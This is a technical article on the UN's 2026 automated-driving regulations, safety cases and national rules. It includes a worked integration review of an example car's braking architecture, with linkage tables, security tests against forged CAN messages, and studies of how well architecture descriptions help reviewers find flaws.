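On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for systems that do all the driving, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. The rules consist of two texts, one for each of two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN experts wrote them in parallel to keep their technical requirements consistent. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China have joined. Under the 1998 agreement, according to a US notice in the Federal Register, each country is expected to start its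 own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give written notice if it cannot.

Regulation No. 185 does not yet apply. On 30 July 2026, the UN notified the members that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected date about a month after the vote, which does not fit the six-month objection period.

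Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road. This comes from the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A safety management system is the set of processes by which the company controls risk throughout the vehicle's life. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-world driving among the required methods, but the manufacturer has to argue from the results that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.

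The draft global regulation requires an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That is stricter than the definition of unreasonable risk in Regulation No. 171, which compares the system with a manually driven vehicle and does not specify how well the person drives. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a proposed amendment to the guidance would have manufacturers explain how they define and apply the standard, and would not presume any single approach to be better. Two manufacturers could then meet the same requirement using different assumptions about the human driver, so a reviewer would have to find out what each safety case assumes.

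A guidance document is meant to help authorities interpret these rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists system descriptions and operating conditions among its subjects. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that the May 2026 version adds explanations and examples but no new obligations. Experts expected to submit a restructured version in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer preparing its first application should check which version its authority uses.

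Traceability also takes on a wider meaning in a safety case. Under Regulation No. 171, the authority's report is traceable if it lists the versions of the documents inspected. A safety case requires control linkage, so that an inspector can trace a claim such as "the car does not brake without cause" to the control and the test. Canada raised the subject with the drafting group in November 2025, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists as "Verification of traceability of safety claims".

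Mutual recognition makes the first inspection especially important. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on authorities' powers would also cover authorities that only receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom's representative answered that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. Other countries will depend heavily on how well that authority reads the safety case.

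The drafters' list of future items from May 2026, as recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the safety case requirements and a review of the mutual recognition provisions. The drafters have asked for a mandate for a second phase with at least two rounds of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts and lists safety case provisions on the agenda for the phase's first meeting, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

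### Where a description fits in a safety case

Developers could already learn how to write a safety case from standards published outside the UN. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver has to address, and leaves the design and the acceptable level of risk to the developer. Philip Koopman, who testified in the Toyota trial, was its main author. ISO/TS 5083, a specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems. At Level 4, the car does not need a driver to take over.

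A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. An architecture description can directly support some of these claims. For others, it only specifies the car, the software and the conditions that the claim is about. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, has a separate symbol for such *context*. The table lists claims that the maker of the example car might make.

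| Claim | What the description contributes | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No braking request reaches the brake controller over the network without passing the monitor | Supports it, by showing every path to the brake controller | A cable that is in the car but missing from the drawing |
| The monitor and the main chain fail independently | Can only count against it, by revealing shared parts | The drawing itself, since both use the radar data from I2 |
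| The brakes release within 200 ms if the driving computer fails | Shows which path to measure | A measurement of 220 ms |
| The network misses a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of five-image sequences | Frames it, by naming the camera, network version and input space | A new network version tested on other images, or a car used outside the input space |
| Ghost braking is rare enough to be acceptable | Frames it | Reports from customers' cars above the limit |

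Engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a *defeater*. It can cast doubt on a claim or on the evidence for it. A measured release time of 220 ms shows that the claim about the brakes is false. If the safety case instead cites the 100 ms that a tester measured downstream of the queue, that measurement gives no reason to believe the claim, though the claim might still be true of a car without a queue. Reviewers who look only for contradictory results will miss this second type of defeater, which an accurate description often exposes.

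Errors in context are similarly easy to miss. If the description names the wrong camera, every test result may be correct but apply to a different car.

Some defeaters appear only after sale. UL 4600 therefore uses *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements tied to a claim, each with a threshold. The maker of the example car could count how many times per million kilometres the car brakes hard with no obstacle present. If the count exceeds the threshold, the claim about ghost braking is false, and the engineers have to change the car or the argument. Experts have proposed adding references on such indicators to the UN guidance.

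The claim about paths to the brake controller also depends on security. Even if the drawing is accurate and the monitor well tested, someone who replaces the monitor's software through I4 defeats the claim. ISO/SAE 21434 requires a separate *cybersecurity case*, an argument that the item is secure enough, and the safety case needs to refer to the part of it that covers I4. Mohamad, Scandariato and Steghöfer reviewed 51 papers on security assurance cases in 2021 and found plenty on why such cases matter, but little practical support for building and maintaining them and few validated methods.

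A serious objection to relying on safety cases at all is that the company selling the product writes the argument, and people who set out to show that something is safe tend to find support for it. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has made this criticism. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that those who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the design flaws behind the fire.

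Fixed tests don't avoid the problem, since a manufacturer can design for the tests and neglect everything else. A reviewer who starts from the defeaters offers better protection. Under Regulation No. 157, the authority picks hazards or cyber threats for spot checks and examines whether the argument is logical and whether the engineers have implemented it in the system. That method would also suit a safety case if the authority chose the hazards itself rather than taking them from the manufacturer's summary.

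### The EU AI Act and national rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep technical documentation, including a description of its architecture, data and testing. This duty does not apply directly to a pedestrian detector that can trigger the brakes, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by vehicle type-approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new rules under the vehicle laws. Until it does, the type-approval file remains the relevant document.

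If an in-car language assistant is not a safety component, the exemption does not cover it, and the ordinary duties of the Act can apply, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. A company that supplies a general-purpose language model must also document the model's capabilities and limits for businesses that build it into their products. The example car's manufacturer could use that documentation in its record for I7, although it will not describe which vehicle functions the model may call.

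The EU already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. They set criteria for assessing whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, and specify the data the manufacturer must report from vehicles in use.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created an authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles. Its safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and secondary legislation sets the detailed requirements. The United Kingdom also belongs to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation No. 185 can apply there.

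American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority examines an architecture description before sale. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. In July 2026 it opened a consultation, running until 31 July 2027, on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and safety management among the possible chapters. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that the agency planned to discuss the guidance at a workshop in early December 2026. For now, a US manufacturer writes a safety case by choice or because a business partner demands one.

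China has moved faster. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported in June that the government would build on the global regulation with more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. China published the resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

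## Running an integration review today

The manufacturer's engineers can check the description of the braking system long before an authority reads it, while they can still change the car. No standard sets out the whole procedure. Wooderson (2025) calls the testing requirements of ISO/SAE 21434 "very high-level" in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*. A technical report with more guidance was awaiting a ballot in December 2025, but it will only be advisory. In the meantime, engineers can use SAE International's 90-page report *Cybersecurity Testing, Verification, and Validation Methods* (2025). Roberts, Marksteiner and colleagues (2024) found that each large manufacturer has its own test procedures, some borrowed from functional safety, in *A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity Validation*.

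The review of the example car follows one reasonable order, and its results and four flaws are invented. The engineers have made one change to the design, moving the monitor program, now called the radar cross-check, to the brake controller so that it no longer shares a processor with the programs it checks. A new cable, I9, brings it data straight from the radar.

### Entry conditions

The review starts from a baseline that contains:

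- the architecture description and the nine interface descriptions;
- the hazard analysis, the TARA and the dependent failure analysis;
- the requirements and the test reports;
- the version of the software, network and calibration values in every control unit;
- a car, or a complete test bench, built to those versions.

Without the last item, reviewers can only compare documents with one another. If a test report covers version 4.1 of the pedestrian network and the car runs version 4.2, reviewers can keep reading the report but cannot accept its result.

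Engineers should wait until the next baseline to correct mistakes that reviewers report. Otherwise, two reviewers may read different versions of the same interface description without realising it.

### Who should review

People who write a description tend to overlook what they left out of it. ISO 26262 calls for more independence between authors and reviewers as the ASIL rises. The review team for the example car has specialists in functional safety, security, vehicle networks and machine learning, none of whom designed the braking system. The designers attend to answer questions but do not decide what counts as a finding.

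Annex 3 of UN Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to maintain effective communication between the departments responsible for functional safety and cybersecurity. A review team with members from both departments is one practical way to do that. The annex also requires periodic independent audits of the manufacturer's processes. These audits can show that the company held its reviews, but not that the architecture drawing for a particular car is correct.

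It is worth adding someone who repairs these control units, since that person knows connectors and tools that designers may never use.

### Walking along each interface

For each of the nine connections, one reviewer reads the sender's documents and another reads the receiver's. They compare format, units and timing, then ask what the receiver does when data are wrong, late or missing, and who else can write to the connection.

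Asking about timing on I1, I2 and I9 shows that they depend on a shared clock. The fusion program may combine an image and a radar reading only if they are at most 20 ms apart, so both need time stamps from the same clock. The driving computer supplies the time to the radar and the brake controller. To avoid using old data, the fusion program and the radar cross-check both ignore any reading whose time stamp is no newer than the last one.

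If this clock freezes, every new image and radar reading gets the same time stamp. Both programs ignore the new data and keep the last readings they accepted. If a pedestrian was in front of the car at that moment, the driving computer may keep requesting braking after she has reached the pavement. The cross-check will confirm the request with a radar reading that is just as old. The heartbeats continue because a separate timer paces them. The engineers had treated the cross-check as independent because the diagram shows separate computers and cables. The diagram has no line for the time signal, which travels over the same cables as everything else.

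### Trust boundaries and paths to the brakes

At each trust boundary, the reviewers confirm that someone has dealt with every assumption listed in the boundary's record. UNECE's list of threats is a useful second source because the car's designers did not write it. It includes replayed messages that restore old software on a control unit, malicious diagnostic messages, and floods of traffic on a CAN bus. The reviewers can point to a control for each.

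The list also includes debug ports left over from development. The diagram shows none on the driving computer, and the reviewers flag this to be checked on the car itself.

They then start at the brakes and work back to every source of a command.

| Path to the brakes | Controls on the way |
|---|---|
| Driver's pedal, brake controller | None, so that nothing can stop the driver from braking |
| Stability function inside the brake controller | None of the seven under review |
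| Camera and radar, driving computer, I3, brake controller | Message authentication, radar cross-check, braking limiter, heartbeat timeout |
| Mobile network, I5, gateway, I4, driving computer, I3, brake controller | Update signature check, gateway filter, then the same four |
| Workshop tool, I6, gateway, I4, driving computer, I3, brake controller | Diagnostic login, gateway filter, then the same four |

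On paper, an outsider has to get past at least six controls to make the car brake.

### The linkage table

Control linkage can break in either direction. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a framework for governing AI in transport systems, defines a break as an obligation that leads to no evidence or evidence that leads back to no obligation, and detects both by following every link. The reviewers likewise trace each hazard or threat forward to a test result, and each control back to the reason for having it.

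| Hazard or threat | Requirement | Control | Place | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone installs altered software over the mobile network | Install only current software signed by the manufacturer | Update signature check | Gateway, at I5 | Altered, unsigned and outdated packages | All refused |
| A phone app sends commands through the infotainment unit | Pass only listed messages from each source | Gateway filter | Gateway, at I4 | Unlisted messages from I5, I6 and I7 | None reached I4 |
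| Someone forges a braking request | Act only on new, unaltered requests from the driving computer | Message authentication | Brake controller, at I3 | 10,000 forged and replayed requests | All rejected |
| Someone changes brake settings through the diagnostic port | Accept changes only from an authorised tool, with the car parked | Diagnostic login | Gateway, at I6 | Wrong and expired logins; malformed messages | All refused |
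| Ghost braking | Brake hard only if the radar reports an object ahead | Radar cross-check | Brake controller, at I9 | Pedestrian in the images, none in the radar data | Request blocked in 500 of 500 trials |
| None recorded | None recorded | Braking limiter | Brake controller | Requests above both limits | Braking stayed within limits |
| Brakes stay on after the driving computer fails | In a moving car, release the brakes within 200 ms | Heartbeat timeout | Brake controller, at I3 | None | None |

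No one has tested the heartbeat timeout. The manufacturer and the brake controller's supplier each expected the other to test it with the real driving computer. The 100 ms release time has so far only been calculated.

The braking limiter has a test but no requirement. It caps deceleration at 8 m/s² and lets it rise at no more than 10 m/s³, and the supplier carried it over from another customer's car. At that rate, braking takes 0.8 seconds to reach its maximum. From 70 km/h, the car needs about 7.6 metres more to stop than if it braked at 8 m/s² from the start. The extra distance might be justified if the slower rise gives drivers behind more time to react to ghost braking, but nobody has compared the two effects. The test confirms only that the limiter applies its limits, and without a requirement nobody can judge whether those limits are right.

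### Why 71% says nothing about effectiveness

Five of the seven chains (71%) are complete, meaning that every column has an entry and the document behind each entry exists. This figure measures record-keeping and doesn't reflect how strong the controls are or how hard the tests were.

The shared clock does not change the table. The row for the radar cross-check still has a hazard, a requirement, a location, a test and a result, and the result is correct, since the cross-check does block the request when camera and radar disagree. But the clock undermines the assumption that the cross-check and the main chain will not fail together, and the table has no column for that assumption. Reviewers found the problem by asking where the time stamps come from.

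Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) show in *CEDAR-42001* how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. They audited an invented fleet operator against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, and 89.9% of the audit rows conformed. Only 34.3% of the conforming rows also reached their "high assurance" category, which depends on how well the company carries out and monitors the practice. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions of the category. Because the fleet is invented and the rows concern management practices, these numbers do not indicate the size of the gap in a real car. Butt and colleagues similarly accept that complete traceability in both directions, which their own tool reports, does not show that an organisation is ready in practice.

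The percentage is still useful for finding unfinished work, as long as the reviewers list the two incomplete rows beside it.

### Tests that could prove a row false

For each row, the reviewers ask what result would contradict it and whether any test so far could have produced that result.

| Test | Row it challenges | Result that would contradict the row |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Heartbeat timeout | The driving computer freezes and the brakes are still on after 200 ms |
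| Forged or replayed messages on a test bench | Message authentication, update signature check | The brakes respond, or the gateway accepts an altered or outdated package |
| Malformed or late data | Diagnostic login, braking limiter | A session opens, a control unit stops working, or braking exceeds a limit |
| Sensor disagreement | Radar cross-check | The car brakes hard for an object that the radar does not report |
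| Bus recording | Gateway filter | An unlisted message appears on I4 |
| Port and firmware inventory | The architecture description | The car has a port or a software version that the documents lack |

Published guidance varies by control. Roberts and colleagues report that international standards recommend broad methods such as vulnerability scans and *fuzz testing*, in which testers send large amounts of malformed data. China has published more specific test methods for particular parts. Code of China's *GB/T 40857-2021 Technical requirements and test methods for cybersecurity of vehicle gateway* (2021) covers the gateway, Code of China's *GB/T 44778-2024 Technical requirements and test methods for cyber security* (2024) covers diagnostic interfaces, and *GB 44496-2024* (2024) covers software updates. Manufacturers outside China can use these methods as a starting point even where they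 have no legal force.

*Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025), on work at the truck maker Scania, describes several ways to forge messages. In one, a compromised control unit sends messages under another unit's identifier. In a second, it records genuine messages and resends them later. In a third, an attacker silences the genuine sender and imitates its timing. On I3, the first attack tests the authentication tag and the second tests the counter. The third tests the tag too, and also the heartbeat timeout, because a steady stream of messages with invalid tags must not count as a heartbeat.

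Forging braking requests on a public road is dangerous, so testers need a bench. *FAV-NSS* (2025) describes one that connects to real hardware, replays attack messages from public data sets and records bus traffic. The bench can also return a control unit to a known good state after an error. Otherwise, a unit still recovering from one attack might fail the next test because of the earlier attack.

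The 10,000 rejected forgeries in the linkage table show that the authentication check is switched on, but they are weak evidence of the tag's strength. With no successes in 10,000 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the acceptance rate is about 1 in 3,300, while a 24-bit tag should allow only 1 in 16.8 million. Confirming that rate by guessing would take about 50 million forgeries, or nearly 12 days at 50 messages a second. Testers learn more by checking the tag calculation itself. For a different in-vehicle protocol, *The Golden Tester* (2026) uses *test vectors*, which are inputs with known correct outputs, to check key generation and other cryptographic operations on simulated control units. On I3, test vectors would also show whether the two suppliers compute the tag differently.

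A security test's pass criterion deserves as much attention as its attack. *STAF* (2025), a paper on generating security tests with language models, includes a script that sends a control unit a diagnostic message only one byte long. The script waits up to five seconds for an answer and reports a pass if the unit refuses the message or does not reply, so a unit that crashed would also pass. A better test would follow the malformed message with a valid one and check that the unit still answers.

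The shared clock needs its own test, which nobody would have thought of from reading the linkage table. Testers have a simulated pedestrian cross in front of the car, freeze the time signal, remove the pedestrian and check whether the brakes release.

Reviewers also have to decide how much testing is enough. The IEEE (2024) standard for verification and validation covers interfaces and varies its requirements with a system's integrity level. ISO and SAE are drafting a similar scheme for vehicle security. As Wooderson describes it, analysts give each cybersecurity goal an assurance level based on the possible impact and the route of attack. The requirements derived from a goal inherit its level, and engineers develop each control unit to the highest level among its requirements. A goal of preventing remote forgery of braking requests would probably get the top level, and the brake controller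 would then need that level too. But Wooderson lists as an open problem exactly how the level should change the work, so a reviewer who sees a high level for the brake controller still has to ask which tests it led to.

### Comparing the description with the car

One way to check the documents against the as-built system is to record its bus traffic. Testers drive the car and log every message on I3 and I4. A program can then compare each message's identifier, length and rate with the interface description, including the 180,000 heartbeats that I3 carries in an hour. Any recorded message missing from the description is a finding. A described message that never appears may only occur under other conditions, so the testers also record a software update, a workshop session and a simulated failure.

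For the port and firmware inventory, the team opens the control units of a production car, lists every connector and contact that could carry data, and reads out the software and configuration versions. Roberts and colleagues found similar advice in Chinese standards, which recommend looking for exposed debug interfaces, checking how they authenticate users, and searching for hidden ways in.

The team finds a service port on the driving computer's circuit board that is missing from the diagram. The team's repair technician already knew that the supplier uses it to load software onto repaired units. The port accepts unsigned software, and its path to the brakes runs through the driving computer and I3, bypassing the gateway's controls.

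Someone who loads their own software this way can have the driving computer send braking requests with valid authentication tags. They also control the clock, and by freezing it while there is an object ahead, they can make the radar cross-check keep confirming that object. The heartbeat timeout does not trigger, because the driving computer is still sending heartbeats. Of the seven controls, only the limiter still restrains the braking, and nobody knows why it is there. The reviewers had found the clock and the limiter separately, and neither had looked urgent. An attacker would need physical access to the car, or to a driving computer later fitted to it, so they could not attack a whole fleet remotely this way.

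The port does not change the 71% either, because the table lists controls and the port is a way around them. By testing the timeout and writing a requirement for the limiter, the engineers could raise the figure to 100% with the port and the shared clock still in the car.

An inventory covers one variant of the car at one point in time. A supplier can change a circuit board between production runs, and authorities normally check a factory's control methods under UN Regulation No. 155 only once every three years. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the inventory on samples from production.

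### When a security control blocks a safety function

Suppose the brake controller rejects a genuine request to brake for a pedestrian because the authentication check fails. The security engineers want the controller to ignore every message it cannot authenticate, and the safety engineers want the car to brake.

*Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) separates the two concerns by defining the *security level* as one minus the probability that a receiver accepts a counterfeit message, and relating the *reliability level* to the probability that it discards a genuine one. Random errors do little harm on I3. If electrical noise spoils one message in 10,000, the brake controller discards one about every 200 seconds of driving. If that message happens to be the first braking request in an emergency, braking starts 20 ms late, in which time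 a car at 70 km/h travels about 40 centimetres. But if a workshop replaces the brake controller and loads the wrong key, the new unit rejects every message and the car has no automatic emergency braking.

The reviewers follow SMIRK's hazard ratings to settle the conflict, since a driver can make up for a missing braking request but not for a sudden full stop. The brake controller therefore discards any request it cannot authenticate, even in an emergency, and warns the driver if valid messages stop arriving. This argument depends on the driver paying attention, so a driverless car would need a second way to request braking.

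The reviewers also decide against locking out the driving computer after repeated invalid tags. The brake controller measures the time since the last valid message, so forgeries sent between genuine messages don't affect the timer. The record for I3 names the manager who accepted the risk that an attacker could keep guessing tags. A bench test sends invalid messages during an emergency stop to confirm that the car keeps braking.

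An attacker can also keep genuine messages from arriving. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) points out that a CAN bus very rarely fails by accident, but an intruder with access to it can easily make it fail by flooding it. The reviewers therefore ask for the loss of I3 to be analysed as something that can happen at the worst moment, even though an analysis of faults alone might reasonably give it little attention.

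The team checks the other controls for the same kind of conflict. Dantas and colleagues give the example of a firewall that blocks legitimate messages. In the example car, this could happen if an update adds a setting for the braking program but the gateway filter still uses the old list. The filter's list therefore belongs in the same baseline as the messages.

Authentication also uses part of the time allowed for releasing the brakes. *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) describes work on trading security against control performance on a CAN network. If the driving computer needs 3 ms to compute a tag and the brake controller needs 3 ms to check it, the worst-case time to release the brakes rises from 100 to 106 ms. This is well within the 200 ms limit, provided that no queue has been added.

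The reviewers keep the checksum on I3 as well as the authentication code because having both helps with diagnosis. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) suggests that engineers can drop a checksum if an authentication code already protects the message, because the code also reveals corruption. However, a message that fails both checks was probably garbled by noise, while a forgery or a wrong key is more likely if only the authentication fails. An attacker could send bad checksums to imitate noise, so the workshop should treat the pattern of failures as a hint.

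### Findings and closure

Surve and colleagues sort audit results into five grades: conformity, opportunity for improvement, minor nonconformity, major nonconformity and not assessed. An unmet requirement moves up a grade when its consequences are serious enough. The heartbeat timeout fits "not assessed", because nobody knows yet whether the control works.

| Finding | Grade | Evidence that closes it |
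|---|---|---|
| Service port missing from the diagram | Major | Production units refuse unsigned software at the port; the diagram, the TARA and the table of paths to the brakes include it |
| Radar cross-check shares a clock with the camera path | Major | The brake controller measures the age of radar data with its own timer, and the brakes release in the frozen-clock test |
| Heartbeat timeout without a test | Not assessed | Measurements with the driving computer frozen, in a moving car and at a standstill |
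| Braking limiter without a requirement | Minor, pending a comparison of the two hazards | A requirement with reasons for both limits, or new limits and new tests |

Closing the first finding requires changing both the diagram and the car. Adding the port to the diagram would make the description accurate but leave the car as easy to attack as before. Someone other than the engineer who made the changes should check the evidence.

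When testers measure the heartbeat timeout, they should also check the driver warning, because Annex 3 of Regulation No. 171 requires the manufacturer to list the warning signal for each failure condition.

Some findings will still be open when the car goes on sale. For each one, the report should state who accepted the risk, why, and by what date the team will review the finding again.

### What triggers a new review

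Under UN Regulation No. 155, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority of every modification that affects the vehicle type's cybersecurity performance or the required documentation. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for further assessment and a new test report. The manufacturer must also confirm at least once a year that its security measures still work. These duties are a legal minimum, and smaller changes should also trigger an internal review.

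| Change | What the team reviews again |
|---|---|
| Retrained pedestrian network | Failure rates, confidence threshold, sensor-disagreement tests, the estimate of ghost braking |
| New camera | I1, the alignment of images with radar readings, all tests of the network |
| New cable route or zone controller | Delays on I3 and I9, heartbeat timeout, time signal |
| New message or function | Gateway filter, trust boundaries, paths to the brakes |
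| New keys or a replacement control unit | Message authentication, including the wrong-key case |
| Revised circuit board from a supplier | Port and firmware inventory |
| Newly published attack | Feasibility ratings in the TARA, even if the car has not changed |

To find out what a change affects, engineers can follow the rows of the linkage table from the changed part. They also have to check what that part shares with other parts, because the table does not record this. For example, a new clock chip in the driving computer would not appear in any row, but it could affect the radar cross-check in another control unit.

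Retraining can make the car less safe even if every control still passes its old tests. Suppose the old pedestrian network caused two false requests for hard braking per 10,000 km, and the radar cross-check blocked 95% of them. The car then braked wrongly about once every 100,000 km. If a new network causes ten false requests per 10,000 km and the cross-check still blocks 95%, the car brakes wrongly about once every 20,000 km, five times as often. The cross-check's program has not changed and its row is still complete, so the reviewers would see the increase only if they repeated the calculation for the whole car with the new network's figures.

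## What studies show about reviewing descriptions

Researchers have studied how much a description helps people find problems and how often it matches the system engineers built. Both affect how well a review works on a real system. Few of these studies concern cars, and none measured what share of a real vehicle's faults a review catches.

### How much a description helps

For *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024), Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked 24 master's students to analyse two open-source Java applications, one per week. Both applications consisted of microservices, small programs that each do one job and exchange messages. The students had the source code and a short written description of each application. For one of the two, they also had a data flow diagram, with links from its items to the matching lines of code. One group had the diagram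 in the first week and the other group in the second. The table gives the average scores.

| Task | Maximum | Without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the port number of one service | 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Name the library behind the gateway | 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| List the services that one service connects to | 2 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Say whether those connections are encrypted | 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
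| Say whether the services check authorisation | 2 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| Name the service that handles authorisation | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Total | 9 | 4.79 | 6.75 |

The total rose by 41%, which chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0025). Nearly half of the gain came from listing connections, the only task with a statistically significant improvement of its own. With the diagram, students only had to follow the arrows, instead of knowing Java well enough to recognise several ways of opening a connection. This result is encouraging because a reviewer who traces paths to the brakes does similar work.

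The diagram did not improve other results. The students also had to cite the code that supported each answer. They scored 2.71 out of 9 for this with the diagram and 3.08 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 35 minutes either way. Students who used the links to the code in most tasks scored 315% higher for their citations than those who used them less. But they chose to use the links, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

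The experiment's tasks were also easier than a review. They asked for facts that the diagram mostly contained, and the researchers wrote the answer key using the diagrams as well as the code. Students reported using the diagram for 88 answers and the source code for 55, and for 34 of those 55 they used neither the diagram nor the links. They therefore gave at least 67 of the 88 diagram-based answers without reporting that they used the code, although some may have followed the links to it. Many students would probably have missed a connection that the diagram left out.

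In the encryption task, none of the connections was encrypted, but the diagrams could not show that someone had checked for encryption and found none. An interface description can avoid this ambiguity with an entry such as "no encryption".

Threat analysis is harder, because analysts have to imagine what could go wrong. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE over three successive years, mostly in teams of about four, to a system for publishing newspapers online. They concluded that STRIDE is easy to learn but slow, and that "many threats go undetected". The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether teams using another method would have missed fewer threats.

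A later experiment compared applying STRIDE to each element of the diagram with applying it to each interaction between elements. The share of threats that teams found differed significantly between the two variants, but correctness and speed did not. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students and a home monitoring system. They again found no significant difference in correctness or speed, but they could not show that the variants were equivalent either. They did not measure missed threats, so they did not test the one difference found in the original experiment, which is also the one that matters most to a reviewer.

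Teams using either variant found relatively few threats involving elevation of privilege. Such threats matter in cars, where a telematics unit could gain the ability to command the brakes. The low count may reflect the checklist more than any oversight by the teams, because STRIDE applies this category only to processes, one of the four kinds of element in a data flow diagram.

Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment in which students using a graphical method of risk assessment found more threats than students using a textual one. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they found the two methods equivalent. So the 41% gain from data flow diagrams deserves some caution, since nobody appears to have replicated that experiment yet.

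Mbaka and Tuma also found that 73% of the 15 replication studies they reviewed had only academic participants. One exception compared two kinds of fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause an accident. The researchers ran the study with seven doctoral candidates, then repeated it with 11 practitioners. In both groups, the two methods gave results of similar quality. Students may therefore be reasonable stand-ins for comparing methods, but they are a poor guide to how many faults a professional review finds, because an experienced network engineer knows where queues and service ports tend to be.

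### How often the description matches the system

Tuma, Peldszus and colleagues (2022), in *Checking security compliance between models and code*, sort the results of such a comparison into three groups. *Convergence* means the code implements what the design calls for, in the right place. *Absence* means something in the design is missing from the code. *Divergence* means the code does something the design does not include. The service port in the example car is a divergence, although in the hardware rather than the code. A gateway filter that appeared on the diagram but not in the software would be an absence.

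In one method, an engineer draws a data flow diagram that records which data are confidential and where the system should encrypt them. A program then extracts the structure of the Java code and suggests matches between parts of the code and items in the diagram, partly by comparing names. The engineer accepts or corrects the matches, and other programs check whether the code implements the planned security.

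Tuma and colleagues tested two types of check on open-source projects. One had a precision of 79.6% and a recall of 65.5%, so about a fifth of its reports were wrong and it missed about a third of what it should have found. The other had a precision of 100% and a recall of 94.5%. The researchers also used the diagram to mark confidential data for an existing code analyser, which cut the analyser's false alarms by up to 62%. This gives even engineers who trust only the code a reason to keep a description.

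The method is harder to use on a car. It needs source code, which suppliers may withhold, and it cannot detect a connector on a circuit board. It also leaves out trust boundaries. Design diagrams also tend to become outdated. Tuma and colleagues cite a survey of open-source projects in which only 26% had ever updated their UML files (UML is a common notation for software design).

Schneider, Kashish and colleagues (2025), in *In Specs we Trust?*, measured how far descriptions can differ from code. They examined 4,798 packages for Node-RED, a platform for building applications for connected devices from ready-made blocks. Each block's specification states how many inputs and outputs it has. The researchers used a code analyser to count the places where data could enter or leave, and compared those counts with the specifications.

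| Result | Share of packages |
|---|---|
| Code matches the specification (convergence) | 22.8% |
| Code has more inputs or outputs than specified (divergence) | 55% |
| Code has fewer (absence) | 22.2% |

The researchers checked 964 of the detected data flows by hand and confirmed 951, so the analyser rarely reported a flow that did not exist. They did not measure how many flows it missed, so some flows that seem absent may exist. The 55% also includes places where a block writes to a log or displays an error message, which its developer may not have considered an output. On the other hand, two totals can be equal even when the flows differ.

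In a sample of flows, 28% were rated high risk, but the sample included declared as well as undeclared flows. Almost anyone can publish a Node-RED package, while a car maker's suppliers work under contracts and reviews, so these percentages are not estimates for cars. They do show how unreliable interface descriptions can become when nobody has to check them.

The best evidence from inside a car company is Vogelsang and Fuhrmann's (2017) *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, which analysed the driving dynamics and driver assistance features of a future BMW SUV. BMW kept the architecture of these features in a database, and the researchers wrote a program to find every case in which one feature sends data to another. In about three seconds, the program found 1,451 such dependencies among 94 features, and only nine features had none.

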